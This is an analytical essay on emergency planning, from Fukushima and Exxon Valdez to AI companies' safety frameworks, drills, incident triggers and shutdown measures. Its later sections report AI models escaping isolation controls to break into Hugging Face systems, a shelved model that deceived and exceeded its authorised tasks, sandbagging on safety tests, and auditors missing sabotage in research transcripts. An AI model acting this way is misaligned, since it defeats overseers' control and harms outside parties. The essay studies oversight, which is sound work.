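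The plan doesn't seem to have failed for lack of preparation. The FSB, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, found that the authorities could have carried out the resolution "if desired", and that foreign regulators had confirmed they were ready. The signal, the action and the authority were all in place, but there was no commitment to act, because the authorities were free to choose something else once the bank was failing.

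That freedom may have been worth keeping. In the threshold rule, failure was almost certain, and the uncertain number was C, the cost of using the plan in a week when other banks were failing. The takeover calmed the markets, and nobody can know whether a bail-in would have. But large banks are especially likely to fail when markets are already nervous. If nervous markets are a good reason not to use the plan, the authorities will seldom find a good time to use it, and investors who expect this will take less care over whom they lend to. The takeover also left UBS as the only large international bank in Switzerland, so if UBS fails, no Swiss rival of similar size could buy it.

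## When a plan gives false security

The Swiss authorities had a plan they could have carried out, but chose something else. Critics of planning often have a different worry, that a plan can make people feel safer than they are. This criticism combines three claims. A plan may exist only on paper, because nobody has the people or equipment to carry it out. It may be sound but written for a different event. Or having it may make people less watchful, or less willing to spend money on safety. An organisation can fix the first problem by buying the equipment, and the second by widening the plan's assumptions. Only the third could leave it better off with no plan at all.

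### Plans that exist only on paper

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for paper plans such as those for recovering from nuclear war, evacuating people after a meltdown and cleaning up huge oil spills. Organisations plan well for events they handle often, because they can learn from their mistakes. They have no such experience of a catastrophe, but regulators and the public still want to see a plan. So the planners treat the catastrophe as a larger version of something familiar, and their readers take the document as proof that somebody is in control. This can happen without anyone lying, since the planners may believe the plan themselves.

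The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil. Alyeska, the consortium of oil companies that ran the terminal, was responsible for the first response. *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (Clarke 1989) describes its 248-page contingency plan, perhaps two-thirds of which was maps and equipment lists. State regulators had insisted that the plan include a scenario for a 200,000-barrel spill. Alyeska wrote two pages on it and added that such a spill was highly unlikely.

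| | Alyeska's scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Seas under 5 feet, wind of 5 knots | Calm for two days, then winds of 70 miles an hour |
| Equipment barge | At the ship within 5 hours | Almost 10 hours later than that |
| Agencies | Coordinated from the start | Confusion over who could decide |
| Oil | Half recovered at sea, 5% left in the environment | More than 1,200 miles of coast polluted |

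The spill was only about 30% larger than the one in the scenario, and for two days the sea was as calm as the planners had hoped, but the response still failed. Alyeska had planned for a similar event but had assembled people and equipment only for what it considered the most likely spill, of 1,000 to 2,000 barrels. It had 4,000 gallons of dispersant, the chemical that breaks up a slick, when an effective response needed nearly 500,000.

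The barge had no cleanup equipment on board that night. The NTSB believed that a loaded barge could have reached the reef within the five hours. But Clarke doubts that any amount of floating barrier would have contained so much oil. If he is right, the plan would have failed even if it had been carried out well.

The Alaskan spill gives little support to defenders of such plans, who argue that writing them still builds contacts and equipment. An official aboard the tanker knew to call Alyeska's president, as the plan required, but the barge was not loaded. Alyeska's plan also called for protecting Sawmill Bay, the site of an important salmon hatchery, within six hours of a much smaller spill. No major organisation did so for several days, and local fishermen saved the bay with barriers they bought from as far away as Japan and Europe.

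Planning gives real security when it leads someone to buy equipment and keep it ready. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Alaska ordered Alyeska to prepare for a spill of 10 million gallons, with at least 12 responders on duty around the clock, two escort vessels for every loaded tanker, and containment starting within two hours. An inspector can check each of these requirements without relying on the plan's claims.

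It is harder to say how common paper plans are. In an interview about BP's spill in the Gulf of Mexico, Grist (2010) reports that Clarke describes most corporate contingency plans as fantasy documents. The cases in Clarke's book don't show that this is true of most plans, because the book is about events that nobody knows how to manage.

After the Fukushima accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent inspectors to every operating American nuclear plant to check its guidelines for handling a damaged reactor core. Lochbaum (2016), in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, reports that all the plants had guidelines, but only 60% had used them in an exercise and 47% had controls to keep them up to date. At Watts Bar, the guidelines called for operators to turn on hydrogen-removal devices that the owner no longer tested or maintained. These guidelines could pass a check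 on paper, like the surgical checklists that hospitals recorded as complete. The inspections found neglect, but they don't show how many of the guidelines would have failed in an accident.

### Fukushima's planners expected a smaller wave

When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) applied to build the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 1966, it assumed a maximum tsunami of 3.1 metres, the highest on record there. In 2002 it used a new method from Japan's civil engineering society to raise the figure to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres, and moved some pumps higher.

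The same year, a government panel warned that an earthquake of magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench off the coast. According to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013), the company used that warning in a 2008 trial calculation, which gave a wave height of up to 15.7 metres. A sea wall would have cost tens of billions of yen. Managers doubted the calculation and asked the engineering society to review it.

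TEPCO had estimated a wave height close to that of the tsunami that came, which rose to about 15 metres in parts of the site. It also had cheaper options than a wall. TEPCO later conceded that waterproofing the battery rooms or preparing backup power might have prevented the worst of the accident.

TEPCO's planners also assumed that some electricity would remain available. Each reactor had emergency diesel generators, and a reactor that lost power could draw it from a neighbouring one. As with the three hydraulic systems on United 232, a single cause could disable all of these sources. The earthquake on 11 March 2011 cut the outside power lines, the three running reactors shut down, and the generators started. About 50 minutes later the tsunami flooded the generators and switchboards. Units 1, 2 and 4 also lost the batteries that ran their instruments and valves.

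At Fukushima Daiichi, the operators read their emergency procedures by flashlight. According to the U.S. National Research Council's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2014), the guidance did not cover the loss of both generators and batteries. It was written only for accidents that began inside the plant, and it depended on working gauges and switches. Symptom-based procedures did not help either, because the instruments that show the symptoms had lost power.

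At Unit 1, a safety feature had stopped a cooling system that needed no pumps. When the system's control circuit lost power, it signalled the valves to close, as it would if a pipe had broken. The operators could not see the valves' positions and at first assumed that the system was running. They were sure that it had failed by about 18:30, roughly when simulations suggest the fuel began to be damaged. Until almost midnight, the site's emergency centre did not fully understand that the system had failed.

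### Improvising at Daiichi

The site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, saw early that the plant would need another source of water, and at about 17:10 he told staff to prepare to pump it in with fire engines. The procedures did not mention fire engines, and the duties of the emergency centre's 12 teams matched the tasks in the procedures. It was therefore unclear who should do the work, which delayed preparations until dawn.

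Staff also took batteries from their own cars to power gauges and valves. The written steps for releasing pressure from Unit 1's containment, the structure around the reactor, assumed electric power, so operators used drawings to work out how to open the valves by hand. Managers would not send younger workers in, so three pairs of older workers went, and two of the pairs turned back because of radiation. Venting began at 14:30 the next day, with pressure at almost twice the design limit. An hour later hydrogen from the damaged core blew the top off the building.

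Improvisation did harm at Unit 3. Its batteries had survived, and a steam-driven pump was still running on 13 March when operators shut it down, fearing it would break. They planned to switch to a fire pump but had not made sure they could lower the reactor's pressure enough for it to work. The core went without cooling for more than six hours, though it might have been lost anyway because the fire pump was probably too weak.

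INPO (2012), an American nuclear industry body, estimates that the accident displaced more than 140,000 people.

### Who could order venting and seawater

Critics accused TEPCO of delaying the venting to avoid releasing radiation, and of hesitating to use seawater because it would ruin the reactors. TEPCO denies both. Yoshida formally had the authority to take emergency measures, but the site normally sought the president's approval for important ones. He ordered preparations for venting at 00:06 on 12 March, and by about 01:30 the president, the prime minister and the regulator had all agreed. Workers needed another 13 hours to vent the reactor. TEPCO has an obvious interest in this account, but the National Research Council also attributes most of the delay to darkness, radiation and the lack of a manual method.

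The seawater dispute was more serious. Workers began pumping seawater into Unit 1 at 19:04 on 12 March. About 20 minutes later, a TEPCO representative at the prime minister's office reported that the prime minister had not yet approved this and was worried that it might restart the chain reaction. Headquarters decided to suspend the pumping, but Yoshida kept it going.

Yoshida's decision was probably right, because getting water to a damaged core is more important than settling the chain of command. But his authority to decide meant little if he could use it only by disobeying headquarters. Two days later, TEPCO's president overruled him at Unit 2 and ordered the release of pressure from the reactor before the containment vent was ready. Written authority seems to have had little effect once senior people were on the video link.

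### The reactors that survived

Units 5 and 6 at Daiichi were already shut down for inspection but still needed cooling. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 stood above the flood, and TEPCO had installed a cable to link the two units as part of its accident planning. Workers had connected it by 05:00 the next morning, and both reactors reached a safe shutdown. This is the best evidence from the accident that an imperfect plan can still leave useful equipment behind, though it was also luck that the generator was above the water.

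TEPCO's other plant nearby, Fukushima Daini, had four reactors running. The tsunami damaged the cooling systems of three, but one outside power line and the batteries survived, so operators could read their instruments, and they followed their existing procedures. About 200 workers laid most of 9 kilometres of temporary cable in a day, and the company flew in replacement motors. All four reactors were in cold shutdown by 15 March.

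The National Research Council presumes that operators at the two plants had the same training, and attributes the difference to the loss of power. The comparison is persuasive but imperfect, because Daini also had less flooding and no explosions. It suggests that the procedures were good up to a certain point and nearly useless past it, which the Council calls a "cliff edge". Planners who can't say how likely a larger wave is can still ask what would happen if one came. A plan that fails all at once needs more margin than one that fails gradually.

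### Equipment for an unspecified event

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US nuclear regulator required plants to be able to cool their fuel even if a fire or explosion destroyed much of the site. The measures included pumping water with fire engines and running gauges from portable batteries, which is much of what Yoshida's staff later improvised at Daiichi. American officials kept the details secret for years, and TEPCO missed the parts that became public. The company has since said that adopting the measures might have slowed the accident.

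In 2012 the American nuclear industry extended the idea in a programme called FLEX. Plants prepare to lose their normal and emergency AC power and their usual way of getting rid of heat, whatever the cause. Operators first rely on installed equipment and batteries, then connect portable pumps and generators stored in protected buildings at the plant. Depots in Memphis and Phoenix can send more. Standard connections are important because equipment from outside may not fit. Suppliers sent Fukushima Daiichi generators with the wrong voltage and plugs, and 2-volt batteries when it needed 12-volt ones.

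FLEX's planners left the cause of an accident unspecified but still specified the damage. Their basic scenario assumes that the plant's protected batteries work at the start, unlike those at Daiichi Units 1 and 2. Staff must also be able to reach the connection points. But FLEX covers floods, storms and earthquakes with one set of equipment, which is much more practical than a separate plan for each. It has not yet been used in an accident like Daiichi.

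### Planning for the wrong pandemic

For years the British government ranked pandemic influenza among the gravest risks to the country, and it wrote its main pandemic strategy, from 2011, for influenza. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in July 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The planners had assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza from spreading, so they concentrated on treating the sick and managing the deaths, and gave little thought to mass testing, large-scale contact tracing or lockdowns. When Covid-19 arrived, ministers effectively abandoned the strategy.

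The strategy planned for the wrong virus, and it was questionable even for a severe influenza, which might also have been worth slowing down.

Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal in October 2016 with about 950 participants, started seven weeks into an imaginary influenza pandemic, so nobody practised containing an outbreak. Although it rehearsed for the wrong disease, it exposed weaknesses that mattered in 2020, such as the limited capacity of social care, and its report warned that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. By June 2020 the government had completed only eight of the 22 detailed lessons, so Britain's failure also came partly from plans that existed only on paper. A smaller exercise in February 2016, Alice, had used a coronavirus and raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing.

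The Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on how prepared they were for epidemics. The United States came first and Britain second, and both then lost many people to Covid-19. Abbey and colleagues (2020) found that the scores did not predict how well rich countries responded to the pandemic.

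However, simple comparisons of reported deaths made the index look worse than it was. High-scoring countries tend to be rich and have older populations, who are much more likely to die of Covid-19, and these countries also count deaths more completely. When Ledesma and colleagues (2023) adjusted for age and used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, countries with higher scores tended to have lower mortality, although the United States remained an exception.

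These adjustments correct known errors, but some of the researchers had links to the index, and richer countries have many advantages besides preparedness. The index seems to measure something useful on average. It doesn't measure whether leaders will use what their country has, though people in a top-ranked country could easily read it as if it did. On 26 February 2020, President Donald Trump held up a chart of the rankings at a press conference to reassure Americans.

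### Do plans make people complacent?

That press conference shows a leader using a good score as reassurance, but it doesn't show that the score caused the government to do less. Most of the evidence that plans reduce vigilance has the same weakness.

TEPCO's own testimony comes closest to filling this gap. The company finished its severe-accident measures in 2002 and admits that it then became overconfident in them, did little about floods or earthquakes for the next decade, and let training become "a formality". But it says managers had other motives too. They cared most about keeping the reactors running, and feared that asking for new safeguards would suggest that the plants were unsafe and hurt the industry in court. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) recounts an earlier finding, which concerns rules more than plans, that Japan's system let power companies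 excuse themselves by saying they had met the government's standards.

Alyeska disbanded its dedicated spill team in Alaska in the early 1980s and gave its members other main duties, apparently because it had grown confident. *A Report to the President* (May 1989) traces this complacency to more than 8,700 safe oil shipments. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission (1990) also blames commercial pressure, since tankers broke the original rules to avoid slowing down for ice. A company with a good record and a tight budget might have relaxed just as much without a plan.

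All of this evidence also comes from testimony given after a disaster, when people look for complacency and tend to find it. None of these inquiries compared similar organisations with and without plans, or looked at planners who had stayed alert and had no accident. The claim that plans create false security is plausible, but the evidence is too weak to justify not writing one. Regulators could test the claim by tracking whether spending on training and maintenance falls more in the years after they approve a site's plan than it does at similar sites still waiting for approval.

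## What AI companies and governments have prepared

Companies that build advanced AI have had far fewer accidents to study than Alyeska and TEPCO, which planned for disasters in industries with decades of accidents behind them. Most of the AI companies' plans are frontier safety frameworks, published policies on which model capabilities require which safeguards. These frameworks cover misuse, such as using a model to make a biological weapon. Many also cover alignment failures, in which a model pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend.

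### Why there may be little time

Suppose a company finds that one of its models has been hiding mistakes in the code it writes, and that the company is using that code to train its next model. Managers have to decide whether to stop the training run, whether to let staff keep using the current model, and whether to trust its past work. The evidence may be as ambiguous as the alarms at Palo Verde, and the next model trains further each day they wait.

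There may be even less time once AI does much of the research. One of the "Critical" thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a model that lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. Its example is four weeks for a jump as big as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3. OpenAI warns that new risks could then appear faster than its oversight could find and deal with them.

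If a new generation of models arrives every four weeks at five times the 2024 pace, one would arrive about every 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. OpenAI promised to review its framework at least once a year. In a year, two or three generations would arrive at the 2024 pace, and 13 at the faster pace. Anthropic aimed in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) to finish a full round of capability tests within about a month. At four weeks per generation, each round would end just as the next model arrived.

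Progress has not sped up that much so far. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

The time pressure is easy to overstate. Like operators who shut down a reactor, a company that pauses a training run usually ends up in a safer position and loses mainly time and money. It can then study the evidence for weeks. But a pause helps less if the model has already reached outside systems, or if the company relies on the model for protection. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will soon do most of the company's security work, including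 defending against other models. Switching off a suspect model could then weaken the company's defences. The case for deciding quickly is therefore strongest for the first stop. Managers can usually take longer to decide when to restart, although commercial pressure may make that feel urgent too.

### OpenAI's safety drills

The first version of OpenAI's framework (OpenAI, 2023) recommended a safety drill at least once a year, so that staff could practise "default" responses to foreseeable emergencies and build "muscle memory". OpenAI also wanted to test those responses against the pressures of its own business and culture. That was sensible, because the operators at Watts Bar had a rule to stop when unsure and still gave way to schedule pressure.

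In the April 2025 version, OpenAI "deprioritized" the drills in favour of continuously assessing its safeguards and red-teaming them (having people attack them to find weaknesses). OpenAI called this approach more durable. It does avoid one problem with yearly drills, that skills fade between them.

Red-teaming doesn't test people the way a drill does. It can show whether a filter blocks a dangerous request, but not whether a researcher who notices something odd late at night knows whom to call, or whether an executive will stop a training run a week before a launch. OpenAI kept a fast-track procedure for risks that develop quickly. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews the case urgently, and its chair arranges an immediate response with the chief executive or a delegate. If nobody rehearses this procedure, its first use will be in a real emergency.

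The 2023 version put a dedicated Preparedness team in charge of the drills. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

### The first Critical model

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework did not specify safeguards for models at the Critical level. Its rule was that OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards strict enough for that level, and the company expected to update the framework before any model got there. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities and argued that the framework was not much of a commitment.

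On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI wrote that its preliminary tests could not rule this out. By 1 September it had more evidence, and in *Path to Astra* it designated Astra as its first Critical model.

By 18 August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, without waiting until it was certain. Reinforcement learning is a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold, and many workloads involving Astra stayed paused until they could meet new security rules. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused any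 of its AI development over safety.

The trigger worked in part, because OpenAI acted while the evidence was still uncertain and gave up research time. But OpenAI did not fully "halt further development", since Astra training and testing continued wherever the new rules were already met. The wording arguably allowed this, because the halt lasted only until OpenAI had specified its safeguards, and OpenAI itself decided what was good enough. Similarly, the manager in charge of the restart at Watts Bar could sign off its conditions.

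We also can't tell whether the threshold alone would have led to a pause. OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems in July, and OpenAI gave both events as reasons for slowing down.

One argument for leaving the safeguards blank is that detailed ones would probably be out of date by now. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI considers its framework, most of which dates from December 2023, out of date for models that can hack on their own. An instruction to stop until the company knows more still works, much as Palo Verde's functional recovery procedure worked without a diagnosis. But OpenAI had to write the missing safeguards within weeks, while its researchers and its business waited.

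### An incident plan meets an incident

In May 2026 OpenAI described its AI Safety Incident Response Plan in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The plan has three stages:

1. **Detection and triage.** A warning may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff decide whether it counts as an AI safety incident and how severe it is, then notify the right teams.
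2. **Investigation, mitigation and response.** Response teams contain the incident if necessary and establish its root cause, scope and impact. They then work on longer-term fixes and may hold a retrospective.
3. **External reporting.** Staff work out whether the law or a voluntary commitment requires OpenAI to tell anyone outside the company.

The published description gives no time limits for the first two stages and does not name anyone who can stop a model.

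In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing security tests got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had seen warning signs as early as late May, and that some of the early signs should have led to a faster response. OpenAI lists weaknesses in how it escalated those signs among the causes.

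The company has since set clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. These are several of the parts a complete trigger needs. A tabletop exercise might have exposed the gap with little effort, though nobody can know whether it would have prevented the break-in. The organisers could have given a researcher an ambiguous log and tracked whom the warning reached.

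Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during tests. Meta disclosed a similar case, which Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) attributes to a mistake by an outside testing company.

When OpenAI's new monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The default is therefore to stop when in doubt, whereas a pilot in doubt after V1 continues the takeoff. If most alerts turn out to be false, as most cargo-smoke alarms did, responders may get used to dismissing them, which could make the default less effective.

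Half an hour is a long time if a model is already acting on outside systems, and OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. It took a step towards this in November. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI now stops a training job automatically if its monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. It can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. As with automatic shutdown of a nuclear reactor, one faulty detector could stop safe work or miss a dangerous run unless the system compares readings from several detectors.

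OpenAI also set rules for telling the public about safety incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that any employee may flag a suspected incident and, if overruled, take it to senior leaders. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details. The earliest of the six incidents dated from the previous October, about 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it.

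### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

This is good evidence that an AI company will sometimes give up a product launch to keep to a safety standard. It is weaker evidence about emergencies, because nobody outside the company was using the model and managers had time to think. The decision was more like a pilot refusing to take off than a pilot aborting a take-off at speed. The result depended on alignment tests, so it is also limited evidence about the framework's capability thresholds.

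OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues for a similar check during training. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like these to become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries. It concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

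### Anthropic's changing commitments

Anthropic's May 2025 policy tied capability thresholds to required safeguards. One threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If tests could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed it. The decision belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy.

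Anthropic also promised to write procedures for three kinds of incident and to run exercises to make sure it was ready for them:

- pausing training after a model reaches a threshold;
- a security incident involving a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- a severe jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) or another serious vulnerability in a released model.

Most organisations rehearse responding to harm, but Anthropic's pause exercise would rehearse giving up something valuable before any harm has happened. Anthropic also said it would warn staff that such pauses might come, which matters because pauses would disrupt their schedules. But it did not say how often the exercises would take place or what would count as passing. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published the results of a drill, so outsiders can't tell whether staff practised hard cases or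 easy ones.

In February 2026 Anthropic changed its commitments in version 3 of the policy, arguing that it is not yet possible to set specific tests and safeguards in advance. OpenAI's framework went out of date within three years, which lends this argument some support. In 2025 Anthropic had already left the safeguards for its highest thresholds to a later update.

A company that chooses its test after seeing the model can choose one that the model will pass, and it will be choosing when the model is nearly ready to sell. The critique of OpenAI's framework applies here too, because a policy that doesn't specify how sure the company must be leaves it free to proceed on weak evidence. Even before it knows the right test, a company can settle in advance who will decide and how quickly.

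Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

Acting on a forecast gives a company more time to prepare, but a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. METR had estimated five days earlier that progress had already doubled in speed. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The two positions may be compatible, because METR measured improvement on well-specified tasks, which are only part of research. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.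 Anthropic's reason was that publishing it could speed up other developers.

### Google DeepMind and other developers

Most large AI developers now use capability thresholds in their safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds them in nine companies' policies, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The policies of xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely heavily on numerical benchmark scores, whereas OpenAI combines test results with broader judgement.

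A numerical threshold, like the mark on the bridge in a flood plan, is easier for outsiders to check, but an AI model might hide what it can do. The risks OpenAI studies under its framework include "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently on a safety test than it would in real use. The framework suggests either finding a test that overcomes the problem or assuming that the model is as capable as a cautious upper estimate.

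### What governments require

American states have mostly regulated what companies disclose. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), California's SB 53 has required large developers since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to comply with the California law.

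The companies' own deadlines and the legal ones cover different parts of an incident.

| Time allowed | What has to happen | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds from an order | A research model's output stops | OpenAI |
| 30 minutes from the most serious alerts | Staff pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false | OpenAI |
| 72 hours | The developer reports a critical safety incident | New York, from 2027 |
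| 6 business days | OpenAI publishes a case that needs no further investigation | OpenAI |
| 12 business days | OpenAI publishes a case that needed a minor investigation | OpenAI |
| 15 days | The developer reports a critical safety incident | California |

These deadlines help only after a person or monitor has recognised that something is wrong. In the Hugging Face case, staff saw signs in late May, and the break-in came in July. The weeks in between were the best chance to prevent it, but none of these deadlines would have applied then unless someone had raised the alarm.

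Some American lawmakers wanted to go further than reporting and, in August 2026, were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu.

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. In an accord with President Trump in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The auditors could be useful if they test the plans as well as read them. Outsiders can check readiness, as under Alaska's rules for Alyeska after the Exxon Valdez spill. An auditor could ask a company without warning to stop a training run, then time the response from the first doubtful sign until the run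 stops.

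## Which alignment decisions can be prepared in advance

A developer that suspects a model is pursuing aims nobody intended has to decide whether to stop the training run and, later, whether the model is safe to use again. It can prepare for the first decision far more fully than for the second. An auditor can time how quickly the developer stops a run, because everyone can agree on when the run has stopped, but it is much harder to test whether the developer will judge the model's safety correctly.

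### Sorting the decisions

A lab can prepare a decision in advance if staff can see the sign that calls for it, the same action is right whatever caused the sign, and the action is easy to undo. Suspending a model's work meets all three conditions. A researcher who finds a strange result can suspend the work without knowing whether a software bug or deception caused the result, and the lab can soon restart the work if the alarm is false.

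Deciding whether to trust the model with more research meets none of the conditions. No instrument measures trustworthiness. The right answer depends on the cause of any misbehavior, since a lab may be able to fix a bug in an afternoon but has no such quick fix for deception. A wrong answer may also be hard to undo, because the model could go on to help train its successor. Even complete records may not settle the question. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors with full records did little better than chance at telling corrupted research from honest work, and that most of their alarms would be false if corruption were rare.

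Other decisions fall between these two.

| Decision | How far a lab can script it | What it can settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a run or suspend a model's work | Almost fully | The sign, the person and the time limit |
| Restrict a model's access | Almost fully | A list of its permissions and who can withdraw them |
| Preserve records | Almost fully | What to copy and who keeps it |
| Notify people inside the lab | Almost fully | Names, phone numbers and deputies |
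| Tell governments or other developers | Partly | Contacts and a draft notice |
| Recheck the model's past work | Partly | A register of which decisions relied on which results |
| Restore limited access | Partly | The minimum evidence and who judges it |
| Trust the model with further research | Hardly at all | Who decides, and what does not count as evidence |

A tabletop exercise offers some support for this sorting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. In each run, 11 to 14 officials, former officials and analysts played the president's senior security advisers responding to a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Those who blamed China wanted to prepare for conflict with it, while an attack by an AI system acting on its own seemed to call for rapid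 cooperation with China. The United States could not easily do both. But the participants also identified "no-regret" actions, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, that they would take whoever was responsible.

The exercises show which choices depend on a diagnosis, but they can't show whether the no-regret actions would work. Those actions could also do harm, and participants admitted that they didn't know how much their emergency measures might damage the economy.

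Without agreed triggers for a national crisis, officials can also lose time debating what they are facing instead of responding. This happened when Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which criminals exploited a state-backed AI model (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). The officials also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was.

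### What researchers have proposed

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, urged the US government to write plans for specific AI emergencies, agree on triggers for activating them, and hold regular drills to find their weak points. A year later, in the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) still found no clear thresholds for when to start an emergency response to loss of control, meaning situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. They recommended that developers write escalation protocols and train staff to use them.

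Companies' frontier safety frameworks settle some decisions in advance, but mostly about what to do before an emergency. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare them with the four phases of China's emergency law. The frameworks fit prevention and early warning, while response and recovery need other plans. Zhang and colleagues accept this, saying that they care more about prevention than response. But a lab that becomes suspicious of a model already in use needs a response plan. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes current responses to AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised, and calls for playbooks tested in practice. Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that complete improvisation would probably be too slow in an AI crisis.

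Researchers disagree more about what should count as a trigger. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. They list seven indicators and a scale of warning levels from 0, normal operation, to 5, where corrective measures no longer work. Unauthorized access would make a better trigger than "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, because staff can see that a model has obtained access nobody gave it but can confirm scheming only by investigating. Like the event-based procedure at Three Mile Island, a plan triggered by scheming would require staff to diagnose the problem before they could act.

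Proposals also differ on how sensitive a trigger should be. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends a deliberately low threshold for reporting odd behaviour, so that reports include warning signs as well as confirmed misalignment. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a proposal posted online, would have countries alert each other as soon as a developer lost control of a model, before anyone had confirmed harm. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a playbook from Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) fear that if officials call minor events a loss of control, people will become sceptical of the whole danger.

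Stix and colleagues therefore grade incidents by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. The lowest grade covers events that are relatively easy to contain, and the highest covers permanent catastrophe. Grading makes a low threshold more practical, because a lab can respond to minor signs with limited actions. It might log every oddity, suspend one model over a doubtful safety result, and call the government only about something worse.

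The Apollo playbook also suggests what to prepare while nobody understands which traits of a model lead to a loss of control. It concentrates on things people can decide, such as where they use the system, what resources it can reach and what they authorise it to do. A lab can settle and list these before an emergency, so that staff know what to withdraw when one happens. The difficulty is commercial, since a model with fewer permissions is often less useful.

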